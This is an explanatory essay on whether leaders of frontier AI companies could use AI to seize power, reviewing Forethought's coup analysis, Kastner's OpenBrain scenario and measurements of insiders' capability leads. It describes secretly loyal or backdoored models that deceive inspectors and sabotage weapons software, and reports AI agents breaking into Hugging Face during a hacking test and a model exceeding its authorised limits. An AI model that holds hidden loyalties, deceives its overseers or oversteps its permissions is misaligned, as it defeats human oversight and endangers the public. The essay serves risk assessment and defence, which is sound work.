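# Could the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies Use AI to Seize Power?

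## The question and the people it concerns

Frontier AI companies are the handful of companies that train the world's strongest artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok. A few people inside each company decide who may use its models and for what. Some researchers argue that these companies' leaders could use AI to gain lasting power over a country, or even to overthrow its government.

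The worry is nearly as old as the companies. On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever sent an email, also signed by Greg Brockman, to Elon Musk and Sam Altman. All four were founders of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, and they were negotiating how to turn it into a business. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. Sutskever and Brockman objected that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work). They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, might create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left OpenAI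 in February 2018.

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while Musk was suing the company and chose which messages to include, though some of them help Musk. In an email a week before the exchange, he had proposed a board of twelve to sixteen people on which his own influence would soon fall to a quarter, and said that he ought to lose if all the other directors opposed him. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that he would give up control once AGI seemed close. They also rejected his argument that their freedom to quit was their greatest power over him, arguing that a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

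In the same email, they also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Altman eventually got the job, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI* recounts. Musk's suspicion of DeepMind went back even further. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

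### Who leads the companies now

Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Musk started xAI in March 2023. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and still leads it. Sundar Pichai became Google's chief executive in 2015, and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which does much of Google's frontier work. Altman, Musk and Hassabis, the three men whose ambitions the 2017 email discussed, have therefore all led a frontier AI effort.

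"Company leader" here means whoever has the final say at the company in practice, whether that is the chief executive, a founder or a controlling shareholder. An "insider group" is a few employees or executives who have privileged access to models, training or security and act together, with or without the company leader's knowledge.

Nobody picked these people to hold public power. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Amodei himself spoke of "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the companies and said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". A month earlier he had published an essay on the dangers of AI that listed AI companies as a tier of risk after authoritarian governments. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he pointed to the companies' data centres, expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds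 of millions of users, whom a company could try to "brainwash". By June, Amodei was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that neither governments nor companies could safely have full charge of AI and that each needed checks.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also described a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people, and he promised that OpenAI would resist consolidation. He returned to the subject in an August interview, adding that people frightened of AI's risks might trade away too much liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, took this remark as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei.

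Each man's remedy suits his company. Altman wants AI in as many hands as possible, and OpenAI sells access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* noted that he did not offer competing providers as the alternative to concentration. Amodei wants mandatory testing and more separation of powers inside companies, and he cites a trust that Anthropic already has. This doesn't make either of them insincere, but a leader would have good reason to publish statements like these whether he meant to share power or keep it, so an outsider can't tell from them which he intends. Sutskever and Brockman faced the same difficulty in 2017. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they gave more weight to what he asked for in the negotiation.

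### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

"AI-enabled power concentration" means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over decisions that many people and institutions used to share. It may happen lawfully and without any single dramatic event. The narrower term "AI-enabled coup" means that advanced AI makes it possible for someone to seize control of a state illegitimately. When a sitting head of state or government does this by removing the checks on the office, political scientists call it an executive coup, or self-coup.

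The fullest account of such coups is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published in April 2025. The paper starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fire, officials to process orders and workers to turn up, and any of them may refuse. AI that can do those jobs removes the need to persuade them. It names three developments that would raise the risk of a coup, even in established democracies.

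In one case, called singular loyalty, AI systems openly obey one person or office above the law and everyone else. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. When the president gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. The developers left a gap in the rules, perhaps because the president pressed for it, but nobody hid anything.

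An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while covertly serving one person or a small group. A chief executive might tell the company's AI research systems to train the next model to favour him at critical moments. That model could then pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps to build, and the armed forces might eventually buy drones that run on a distant descendant. Forethought did not think that anyone could easily do this in 2025, because training a model to deceive took a lot of skilled human work and the resulting deception was crude. It expected both obstacles to shrink as AI took over AI research, though it acknowledged that detection methods would improve as well.

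Exclusive access means that a few people can use an AI system far stronger than any available to rivals, regulators or the public. A company might train a model that can break into military networks and reasonably withhold it from the public to prevent misuse, which also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. If the chief executive then demands a personal copy without restrictions or monitoring, he has a weapon that nobody else can match.

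These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to insert a secret loyalty, and if his models are much better than anyone else's, outside auditors may not find it.

The three factors favour different people. A head of state is far better placed to demand singular loyalty from an army, because heads of state usually have formal command of it. Secret loyalty favours whoever controls training, and Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is most likely to benefit from it. Exclusive access could favour either, since a president can demand it on national security grounds and a chief executive can simply take it. Forethought therefore lists company leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* sorts the danger by actor in much the same way, but it draws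 largely on the Forethought report, so their agreement is little extra evidence.

All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Singular and secret loyalty also require governments or armies to use such systems in important posts. Forethought's paper described the necessary capabilities as well beyond the AI of April 2025. AI's hacking ability, at least, has since moved closer to that level. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown frontier models to be tools of national strategic consequence. He was describing his own company's product, though, and a model that can find flaws in software is still far from giving one person control of an army.

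### Influence, hidden control and open seizure

People who worry about the power of AI executives often have quite different outcomes in mind.

The mildest form is unusual corporate influence. A company gets the laws it wants, governments consult it before they act, and its products shape what a large part of the population reads. Amodei cites the American Gilded Age, when companies grew powerful enough to capture parts of the state, and the East India Company, which took on features of a state. The second example shows that a company can dominate a weak state while remaining subject to a strong one. The Company raised armies and ruled territory in India, but it never overthrew the government in London that had chartered it, and that government eventually took over its possessions.

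A company leader might go further and gain lasting control from behind an elected government. Elections would still take place and ministers would still sign the papers, but someone voters cannot remove would make the real decisions. One way this could happen is through dependence on a single AI adviser. Forethought describes a military in which most officers consult the same system, so whoever secretly controls it can tell them all to support a coup at the same time. In a civilian ministry, the controller could instead slant the advice a little every day and gain power without a coup. The company has control, rather than just influence, if the next elected government cannot reverse the arrangement by changing supplier, rewriting the rules or breaking up the company.

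A company's leader might also seize a state openly. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government moves to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to build a vast number of tiny drones, uses them against military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

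Influence, open seizure and hidden control each require different evidence. A company's valuation, number of users and lobbying budget are evidence of influence, but even when they are enormous, they don't show that its chief executive could command soldiers. A case for open seizure needs evidence about force: whether the company's systems run weapons, whether it could build weapons without anyone noticing, and whether the existing army could stop it. A case for hidden control needs evidence about how much officials depend on the company and how hard it would be for them to leave. Influence might well be a step towards either, and Forethought's fictional chief executive does begin with industrial dominance. But a case for either also needs evidence for the later steps, which reports of AI companies' wealth don't provide.

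The same confusion may also lead a reader who finds the drone army absurd to dismiss the whole subject, although hidden control does not require drones.

### What an assessor has to find out

To be a serious candidate for seizing power, a leader needs means, motive and opportunity at the same time. Means are the AI systems, the computing power to run them, and something in the world for them to act on, such as weapons, money or a government's reliance on their advice. Motive may not exist yet. Researchers at Forethought suspect that many people would think of seizing power only if they had an easy chance to do it. A leader's apparent modesty or taste for control today is therefore weak evidence of what they plan or might later do. Opportunity is a period when the people who could stop the attempt either don't notice it or can't act. Outsiders can check means and opportunity far better than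 motive, so most of an assessor's work is on those two.

It comes down to these questions:

1. By what steps could a company leader come to control a country, and which steps require a government or an army to depend on the company's AI first?
2. How far ahead of rivals, regulators and the public are the people inside the company, and for how long?
3. Who can change what a model does, and who would notice the change?
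4. Who can remove the chief executive, in law and in practice?
5. What could investors and cloud suppliers withhold, and would they?
6. What can employees see, refuse to do and report?
7. Could a small group of researchers do what the chief executive cannot, or do it without his knowledge?
8. Does competition between companies favour leaders who want power?
9. What can governments and courts do to an executive, and can they do the same to a head of state?
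10. How does the danger change if an executive and a political leader work together?
11. Do the published estimates rank company leaders above or below state actors, and how did their authors arrive at the numbers?

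## How a company leader could come to control a country

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, told 80,000 Hours that a small group could seize a country in three broad ways. It could take over the existing army, build its own force, or win political office and remove the checks on its power. A company leader holds no office, so he would have to adapt the third route by ruling through people who do. Each route has different preconditions, many of them outside his control.

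### Turning an existing army

Coups need less force than one might expect. Davidson counts about 400 attempts worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, more than 200 of them successful, though mostly outside mature democracies. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, he drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers side with them and the coup succeeds.

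A tenth of an army can beat the other nine-tenths if the majority hesitates. Davidson applies the same reasoning to machines. If 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough to seize power. Machines would also help the plotter keep power afterwards. Human soldiers are often reluctant to fire on crowds of fellow citizens, and a military regime in Ghana handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

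None of this can happen until an army relies on autonomous weapons for much of its fighting. A company leader, unlike a president, has no right to command those weapons, so he would have to build a hidden loyalty into their software or break into many of them at once. Forethought considers a mass break-in possible if one company's AI has designed most of the systems, because they would probably share the same weaknesses. Either way, the armed forces would first have to depend heavily on one company, or at least fall far behind it in cyber defence.

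### Building a force of his own

Davidson knows of no private group that has invented a technology and then used it to take over a country. Raising an army has always required thousands of people, some of whom would reveal the plan, but a fully automated factory has no workers to notice what it makes.

In the fast version of this route, AI progress takes the world by surprise and a company's robot factories quietly produce small military drones. Davidson guessed that as few as 10,000 might be enough to seize the key targets and intimidate the key people. He gave no calculation, and the number is plausible only if the regular army holds back, which it might not. In Singh's account, soldiers hesitate because they would be shooting at comrades and don't know which side the rest of the army is on. Neither reason would apply to officers under attack from a company's drones.

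The slow version resembles Forethought's story of the drone army, but it takes years and happens in the open. Almost everyone welcomes the company's growth. It probably becomes a military contractor, which gives it a good reason to own robot factories. Eventually, the company might be able to take control of the country just by threatening to use those factories to make weapons for itself.

This is the only route that doesn't require the government or the army to use the company's AI. They only have to overlook what the company is building or fail to act on it, for a short time in the fast version and for years in the slow one.

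### Ruling through people who hold office

Elected leaders who become autocrats usually do it gradually. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez came to power, and removing its checks and balances took another ten to twenty years. Davidson finds it hard to see how anyone could do this quickly and legally in the United States. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators serve six-year terms. He thinks a would-be autocrat might instead pressure the courts into accepting something illegal, or carelessly automate the army while in office and then use it to seize power.

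A company leader who rules from behind an elected government doesn't need to change the constitution, but he has no legal claim on anyone's obedience. A president can quickly dismiss an informal adviser. The leader keeps his power only as long as each president either can't manage without him or doesn't realise that he is making the decisions.

He would therefore need officials to rely on his company's AI for most of their advice, and legislators to have their own reasons to protect him. Davidson suggests that a company earning a large share of the economy's income could give legislators those reasons by steering new products and jobs towards particular congressional districts, funding re-election campaigns, and tailoring its lobbying to each member.

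### Kastner's scenario

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes this last route in detail. To make the story concrete, Kastner borrowed dates from *AI 2027*, the group's forecast of extremely fast AI progress, but the project's members think the same thing could happen on a slower timetable. They put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at 2% to 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. The story draws heavily on Forethought's paper, so it illustrates that paper's ideas but isn't separate evidence for them.

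The scenario begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where hundreds of thousands of AI coders do most of the research. The chief executive founded the company to cure diseases and fix the climate. He expects the government to realise soon what AI can do, and then to nationalise his company, regulate it out of business or misuse the technology. Kastner cites the precedent of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb and lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. The chief executive sincerely believes that he would do better than the government, and he also likes being in charge.

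The company's leader lacks the skill to make its models secretly loyal to him and doesn't dare ask his engineers to do it. But he has private, unmonitored access to a helpful-only model, one without the training to refuse harmful requests. In August he orders it to instill the loyalty. The company has never made security a priority, its teams barely talk to each other, and a few compliant employees give him the access he lacks. He puts off deciding whether to ever use the loyalty. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's rules but serves him.

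Later in 2027, the president sets up a committee of officials and company representatives to run OpenBrain. The chief executive loses his special access and becomes one vote among several. Many people would recommend this kind of government oversight, but the committee relies on Agent-4, which talks the more ambitious members out of seizing power for themselves and passes its loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5.

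In early 2028 OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. The committee and Agent-5 persuade the government that it needs a single project to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to transfer the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. The rival chief executives suspect that Agent-5 has a hidden loyalty and get permission to have their own AI systems inspect it. These weaker systems find nothing, and officials dismiss the complaints as envy.

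Agent-5 then spreads through the economy and the government. The military is reluctant at first, but it adopts Agent-5 too and asks it to design the software for autonomous weapons. Agent-5 helps politicians and executives with their speeches and public image, but it helps the chief executive and his allies a little more. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. Chinese diplomats soon negotiate with him first and meet the president only as a formality. Agent-5 has left weaknesses in the weapons software that would allow a military coup, but he never needs one. Kastner compares him to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan while an emperor kept the title.

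The chief executive does the decisive work almost alone, in the first two months. After that he needs other people to make choices that suit him. A president has to shut down the competition, the Pentagon has to accept weapons software from the only remaining supplier, and voters have to elect his friend. Any of them could choose differently without knowing that the AI is secretly loyal to him, simply because they want to keep a second supplier. The AI Futures Project itself believes that a sufficiently worried government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing goals of its own.

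### The four assumptions

Kastner assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals they intend it to have. If they haven't and everyone knows it, a takeover by a chief executive is less likely in the project's view, because the government would probably have to coordinate a slowdown and watch the companies closely. It is more dangerous if alignment has failed and nobody notices, because a leader could carry out a coup with an AI system that only pretends to serve him, and later lose power to it.

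He also assumes that outsiders find it hard to check what goals an AI system has, either because the tests don't work or because nobody runs them properly. This is in tension with the first assumption, as the project admits, because if nobody can tell what goals a system has, it is hard to know whether it has been given the right ones. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages, though they still have work to do. If good checks exist and someone independent runs them, a secret loyalty is very risky. A leader could still act more openly, for example by writing the model's official rules so that conflicts between instructions are resolved in his favour. That would work only if the people who noticed were loyal to him or felt unable to object.

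The third assumption is that one company and one country have a commanding lead. Without such a lead, rivals of similar strength could inspect each other's systems, and an army could buy from two of them. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control a robot while another's has the power to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both, and a secret loyalty in one company's AI gives little reason to expect the same loyalty in its competitor's. Kastner's chief executive starts with a lead of only a few months, which becomes a monopoly only through a presidential order. A government can therefore do a lot to keep this assumption false by refusing to merge the companies.

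Finally, Kastner assumes a power-hungry leader and leaves readers to decide how dubious that is. Without one, this particular plot doesn't happen, but a head of state or a group of insiders could try something similar with the same technology. The assumption is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a leader may start to want control only once he has the chance to take it. Davidson imagines an executive who keeps looking for a bit more influence, finds each increase easy to justify, and only very late hears from his AI adviser that he could take complete control.

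### Why a loyal model is not yet an army

Davidson himself raises the most practical objection to the military route. On AXRP, he said he doesn't expect even a very advanced general-purpose model to command drones and robots directly. He expects an army to use hundreds of specialised systems for that, running hundreds of kinds of equipment and interacting in complicated ways.

A secretly loyal model would therefore have to help design these systems so that its owner could eventually control enough of them, while people at the military contractors, or less powerful AI systems, reviewed the designs. Armed forces already worry about Chinese attempts to take control of their equipment, and a search for foreign sabotage might also uncover sabotage by a chief executive. Davidson thinks the task might be impossible and that nobody can tell in advance.

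A company that trains a secretly loyal model also has to keep that loyalty hidden long afterward, because someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy. A president who wants obedient weapons doesn't face this danger, because he can ask for them publicly and claim a legitimate reason.

These obstacles are weaker if the army rushes or uses a company's AI to review that same company's work. In Kastner's scenario, they fail because the Pentagon misses the weaknesses in its weapons software, which is possible, but Davidson doubts this step. Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense already treats its experiments with generative models as routine infrastructure instead of a fragile, high-risk step. That is a reason to worry about careless adoption, but it doesn't mean that those models control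 weapons. An army that uses a company's AI for analysis is more exposed to slanted advice than to losing control of its weapons.

### Would the leader trust his own AI?

A leader planning a coup of this kind might be being used by his own AI. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover by a chief executive with a loyal AI would look the same from the outside as one in which the AI exploits him and later discards him. The leader can't fully inspect the AI's goals, and the project hopes that this might deter some people from trying.

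Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, argued to Davidson that an AI system that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive can presumably also hide a goal of its own. A chief executive who was 95% sure that it had no hidden goal would still be taking a 5% chance of giving the AI control of the world, even though he already has a comfortable life.

Davidson wasn't convinced. He pointed out that a system able to deceive its maker may not be inclined to, and the company might have good evidence about whether it is. The company could have much better tests than outside inspectors and keep those tests out of the system's training, so a model that had learned to satisfy the inspectors might still be unable to fool the company. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can hide goals of their own, because a company could put a million AI researchers to work on creating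 a loyalty, while a model with its own agenda would have to work out how to hide it without help.

Davidson also argued that companies already accept some risk of misalignment. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is misaligned and releases it anyway, training the model to favour the chief executive may not raise that figure much. Filan answered that a leader plotting to seize power would also push the AI into the army and the economy faster than he otherwise would, which would give it more power if it turned out to be disloyal. Davidson agreed that this would give a leader who worried about misalignment a reason to hold back. Filan conceded that a little extra deployment might make little difference if the company was already deploying its AI everywhere.

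The argument therefore applies somewhat to a cautious leader but very little to a confident one. It also assumes that the leader compares the gamble with a pleasant life as a chief executive. Kastner's character compares it with losing his company to a government he considers incompetent, which makes the same odds look better. He also creates the loyalty before deciding whether to use it, so his fear of the AI might not stop him until the loyalty is already in place.

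### Can quiet persuasion change who rules?

When Kastner posted his story on a discussion forum, one reader doubted the political half of it. In the story, Agent-5 mostly gives slightly better help to the chief executive's side and slightly favours him in the media. The reader guessed that such subtle methods could multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by at most about ten (a Bayes factor of 10). That would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, and a chance of 10% to slightly more than half. The reader added that if the chance were already 10%, the world would have a serious problem even without secret loyalties.

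The reader compared Agent-5 with TikTok, which they thought could never have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party into power. Many people are pushing hard for other outcomes, and the losers tend to notice when something strange happens. An AI system that pushed harder would have to do visibly bad things and then cover them up.

Kastner replied that Agent-5 could act all over the internet at once and tailor its influence to each person, while the chief executive, who starts with wealth and prestige, took credit for the benefits it brought. He tentatively thought that political skill at the level of the best humans might be enough if the AI also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The reader partly conceded after learning that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as wildly superhuman at politics. They thought the plan more likely than not to work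 with an AI that good, but maintained their objection for any weaker AI.

Their disagreement is mostly about how good AI will become at politics, and nobody has measured that for a system like Agent-5. An earlier draft of the story had a military coup instead of a political one. Kastner dropped it because he thought an AI able to defeat the army could probably find a gentler way to take power. The political coup therefore also requires a highly capable AI.

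*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, recounts a similar argument between its author and a friend. The friend thought that power behaves roughly like an efficient market, because people adapt to new tricks and push back. The author answered that historical figures have risen to great power, so a superintelligent AI could pick human proxies and help them do the same. But we know of those figures because they succeeded, and their examples tell us little about the odds for one person chosen in advance. The author's idea of backing several proxies at once is more useful to a plotter, since only one of them needs to win, and it suits a company leader who wants to exercise power through someone else.

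Davidson doubts that AI will be able to convince people of just anything, because they form their opinions through sources they have trusted for years. But he thinks an assistant that someone consults every day could earn that trust, and that a secretly loyal one could then nudge millions of people over a long period.

### What to look for early

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, and a company could show several of them without anyone planning a takeover. An assessor should look for signs that appear together and ask whether the company gives outsiders enough information to test the innocent explanations.

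On any route that depends on the company's AI serving its leader, the first signs would appear inside the company:

- The chief executive can use an unrestricted model without anyone reviewing what he does with it.
- The company stops reporting new abilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design, or finds reasons why its disclosure promises don't cover them.
- The rules for internal models are secret, or don't settle whether the law or the company's leadership comes first.
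- An undisclosed project on political influence grows beyond ordinary lobbying.

If the leader were going to turn an existing army, an assessor should expect to see:

- Most new autonomous weapons come from designs by one company's AI, even if different contractors build them.
- The people who inspect those designs depend on the same company's models.
- The armed forces waive reviews because of a crisis, or drop plans for a second supplier.
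- Nobody has settled whether an autonomous weapon should refuse an illegal order.

A leader building his own force would leave more physical traces:

- The company or its subsidiaries move quickly into robots, drones, materials and energy.
- Its factories employ very few people, and government inspectors can't see what they produce.
- It could switch from civilian to military production within months, and no agency is tracking how long that would take.
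- Large amounts of its computing power go to work that it won't explain.

Control from behind an elected government would show up mainly in what officials can no longer do without the company:

- The government merges rival AI projects into one, or gives their computing power to the leader's company.
- Ministries and legislators take advice from a single AI system and have no tested replacement.
- People close to the company fill advisory posts as independent experts leave.
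- The company directs investment to the districts of legislators who oversee it.
- Officials start clearing decisions with the company leader before they take them to the people who are legally responsible.

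## Measuring how far insiders are ahead of everyone else

Kastner's fictional company is three to six months ahead of its American rivals when the president hands it their computing power. That could mean a slightly better product or, if AI is improving fast enough, a system that nobody outside can defend against. An assessor therefore needs to know what the insiders can do with their head start as well as how long it is. Four measurements help:

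- the months between a model's first use inside the company and its public release
- the abilities that the company removes or blocks in the public version
- the computing power that it reserves for its own use
- the distance to the nearest rival's best model.

Insiders can be far ahead on one measure but not on another. A company might release a model within weeks but withhold its hacking abilities, or release everything and still have far more computers to run it on than outsiders do. It also matters who the insiders are. A model that thousands of employees use every day gives the chief executive much less of a private advantage than one that only he can use.

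### From months to capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks progress by measuring each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. If the horizon doubles every D months, insiders who are L months ahead have models with a horizon 2^(L/D) times as long as everyone else's.

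Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, and a six-month lead about 2.8. If the public's best model can handle five-hour tasks, insiders with a six-month lead have one that can handle fourteen-hour tasks. The same lead is worth much more when progress speeds up:

| Horizon doubles every | Six-week lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
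|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2.6 | 8 | 64 |

Seven months is about the average that METR found for 2019 to 2025. The two fastest rates are hypothetical. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly argues that two months of company employees' inside information could be worth far more during very rapid progress, and that the delay before outsiders catch up could grow or shrink.

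A time horizon 2.8 times as long doesn't make a leader 2.8 times as powerful. If a model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time, a plan that needs ten of them in a row, with no second attempts, works about once in a thousand tries. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, which is a poor guide to whether a model could win over a general or run a weapons factory. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A leader might therefore get much better hacking tools long before better drones.

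A small gain can also matter more than its factor suggests. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser but can't exploit it is of little use to an intruder, while a slightly better one might let the intruder take over the computer. The factor shows how quickly a gap widens, but assessors still have to test for the abilities that each route to power requires. The horizon is also becoming harder to measure. In May 2026, METR said its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

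### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review, the first the company had carried out before internal use. On 7 April Anthropic said it would not release the model generally, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. With a four-month doubling time, a six-week lead amounts to a factor of about 1.3.

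The public waited until 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, when Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant blocks lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic kept this division for version 5.1 in September, although Fable 5.1 allows some searches for software vulnerabilities. For ordinary work, the public was therefore about three and a half months behind staff, while the models' full hacking abilities still had no public release date. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, though its own safety policy did not require this, and it chose which partners got access.

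OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed a similar course. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. Staff had some version of Astra at least 27 days before any customer, and probably longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of the model's training after a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

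At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access later. Published scores can therefore overstate what ordinary customers can do with the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran it with Daybreak Blue access, which ordinary customers don't have. The restriction is also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and the company relies on other safeguards to stop the rest.

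For some models, outsiders can't calculate how long staff have access before customers do. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when staff began using it or when customers will get it. Outsiders also can't assume that staff are using it freely, because the Press Trust of India had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI was pausing most work in which its most capable models use tools.

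OpenAI also has an unreleased mathematics model. In September, the company credited it with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians can therefore confirm that the model is remarkably good at mathematics, but they can't learn from the manuscripts whether it can also plan a political campaign or break into a military network.

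### The computers to run it on

Releasing a model doesn't give everyone equal use of it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Suppose a company runs ten million copies and its chief executive reserves 1% for himself. He would have 100,000 copies working around the clock, while a regulator with the same model but a smaller budget might have only a hundred.

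Forethought points out that senior figures could direct computing power to their own projects, and recommends that companies disclose how they use it. An assessor would want to know how much goes to customers, how much to research that many employees can see, and how much to work that only a few executives approve. Current models can't replace human experts completely enough to make this as urgent as the withheld hacking abilities. If later models can, control over computing power may become insiders' largest advantage, and releasing the models publicly wouldn't remove it.

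### How quickly others catch up

A head start helps a leader less if his rivals are close enough behind to inspect his systems. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Seven models held the record score between 7 August 2025 and 9 June 2026, and the median one kept it for 47 days.

The leading company changed less often than the leading model. OpenAI built six of those seven models and mostly broke its own records. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead for 23 days in late 2025, and OpenAI then led for 180 days until Claude Fable 5 passed it. Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, a difference well within the margin of error. A company can therefore stay in first place for half a year with a lead too small to give it much power.

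Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September, about four and a half points above Fable 5. That is slightly more than the frontier usually gains in three months, the time between the two releases. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1 by then. In its own comparisons, Artificial Analysis (2026) found on 9 September that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on its general and coding indexes, although Astra did the work at a lower cost.

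Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Four months is a low estimate, because Epoch's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical samples. The lag grows to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, so an 8-point gap is also equivalent to a little over six months.

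If open models trail the best public models by six months, and company staff get each new model three months before the public, people who depend on open models are nine months behind those staff. With a four-month doubling time, the insiders' horizon is almost five times as long. That is a substantial advantage in a contest between hackers, but much smaller than the overwhelming superiority that Forethought's coup scenarios assume. A government that can buy from a rival frontier company faces a much smaller gap.

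However, these comparisons mostly cover released models. While OpenAI held the record in March 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, which the company considered a striking improvement on its previous best model. Anthropic may have been ahead for weeks without outsiders knowing.

### When a small lead could become a large one

An AI system that can do AI research helps its makers build a better one sooner, and the better one speeds up research again. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the pace of research could change suddenly as a result. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. AI adds little to total research effort while its share is small, but once it matches the human contribution, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's rate.

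Their argument is about overall progress. Whether faster research helps one company pull away from its rivals depends on whether they speed up too. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its research doubles in speed. Over the next three months it makes six months' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes three. Its lead is now six months at the old pace, which raises its advantage in time horizon from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.8. But the rival has now reached the level at which the leader's research sped up. If the rival's research also doubles in speed, the gap stops growing. The rival is still three months behind by the calendar, but each of those months represents twice as much progress as before.

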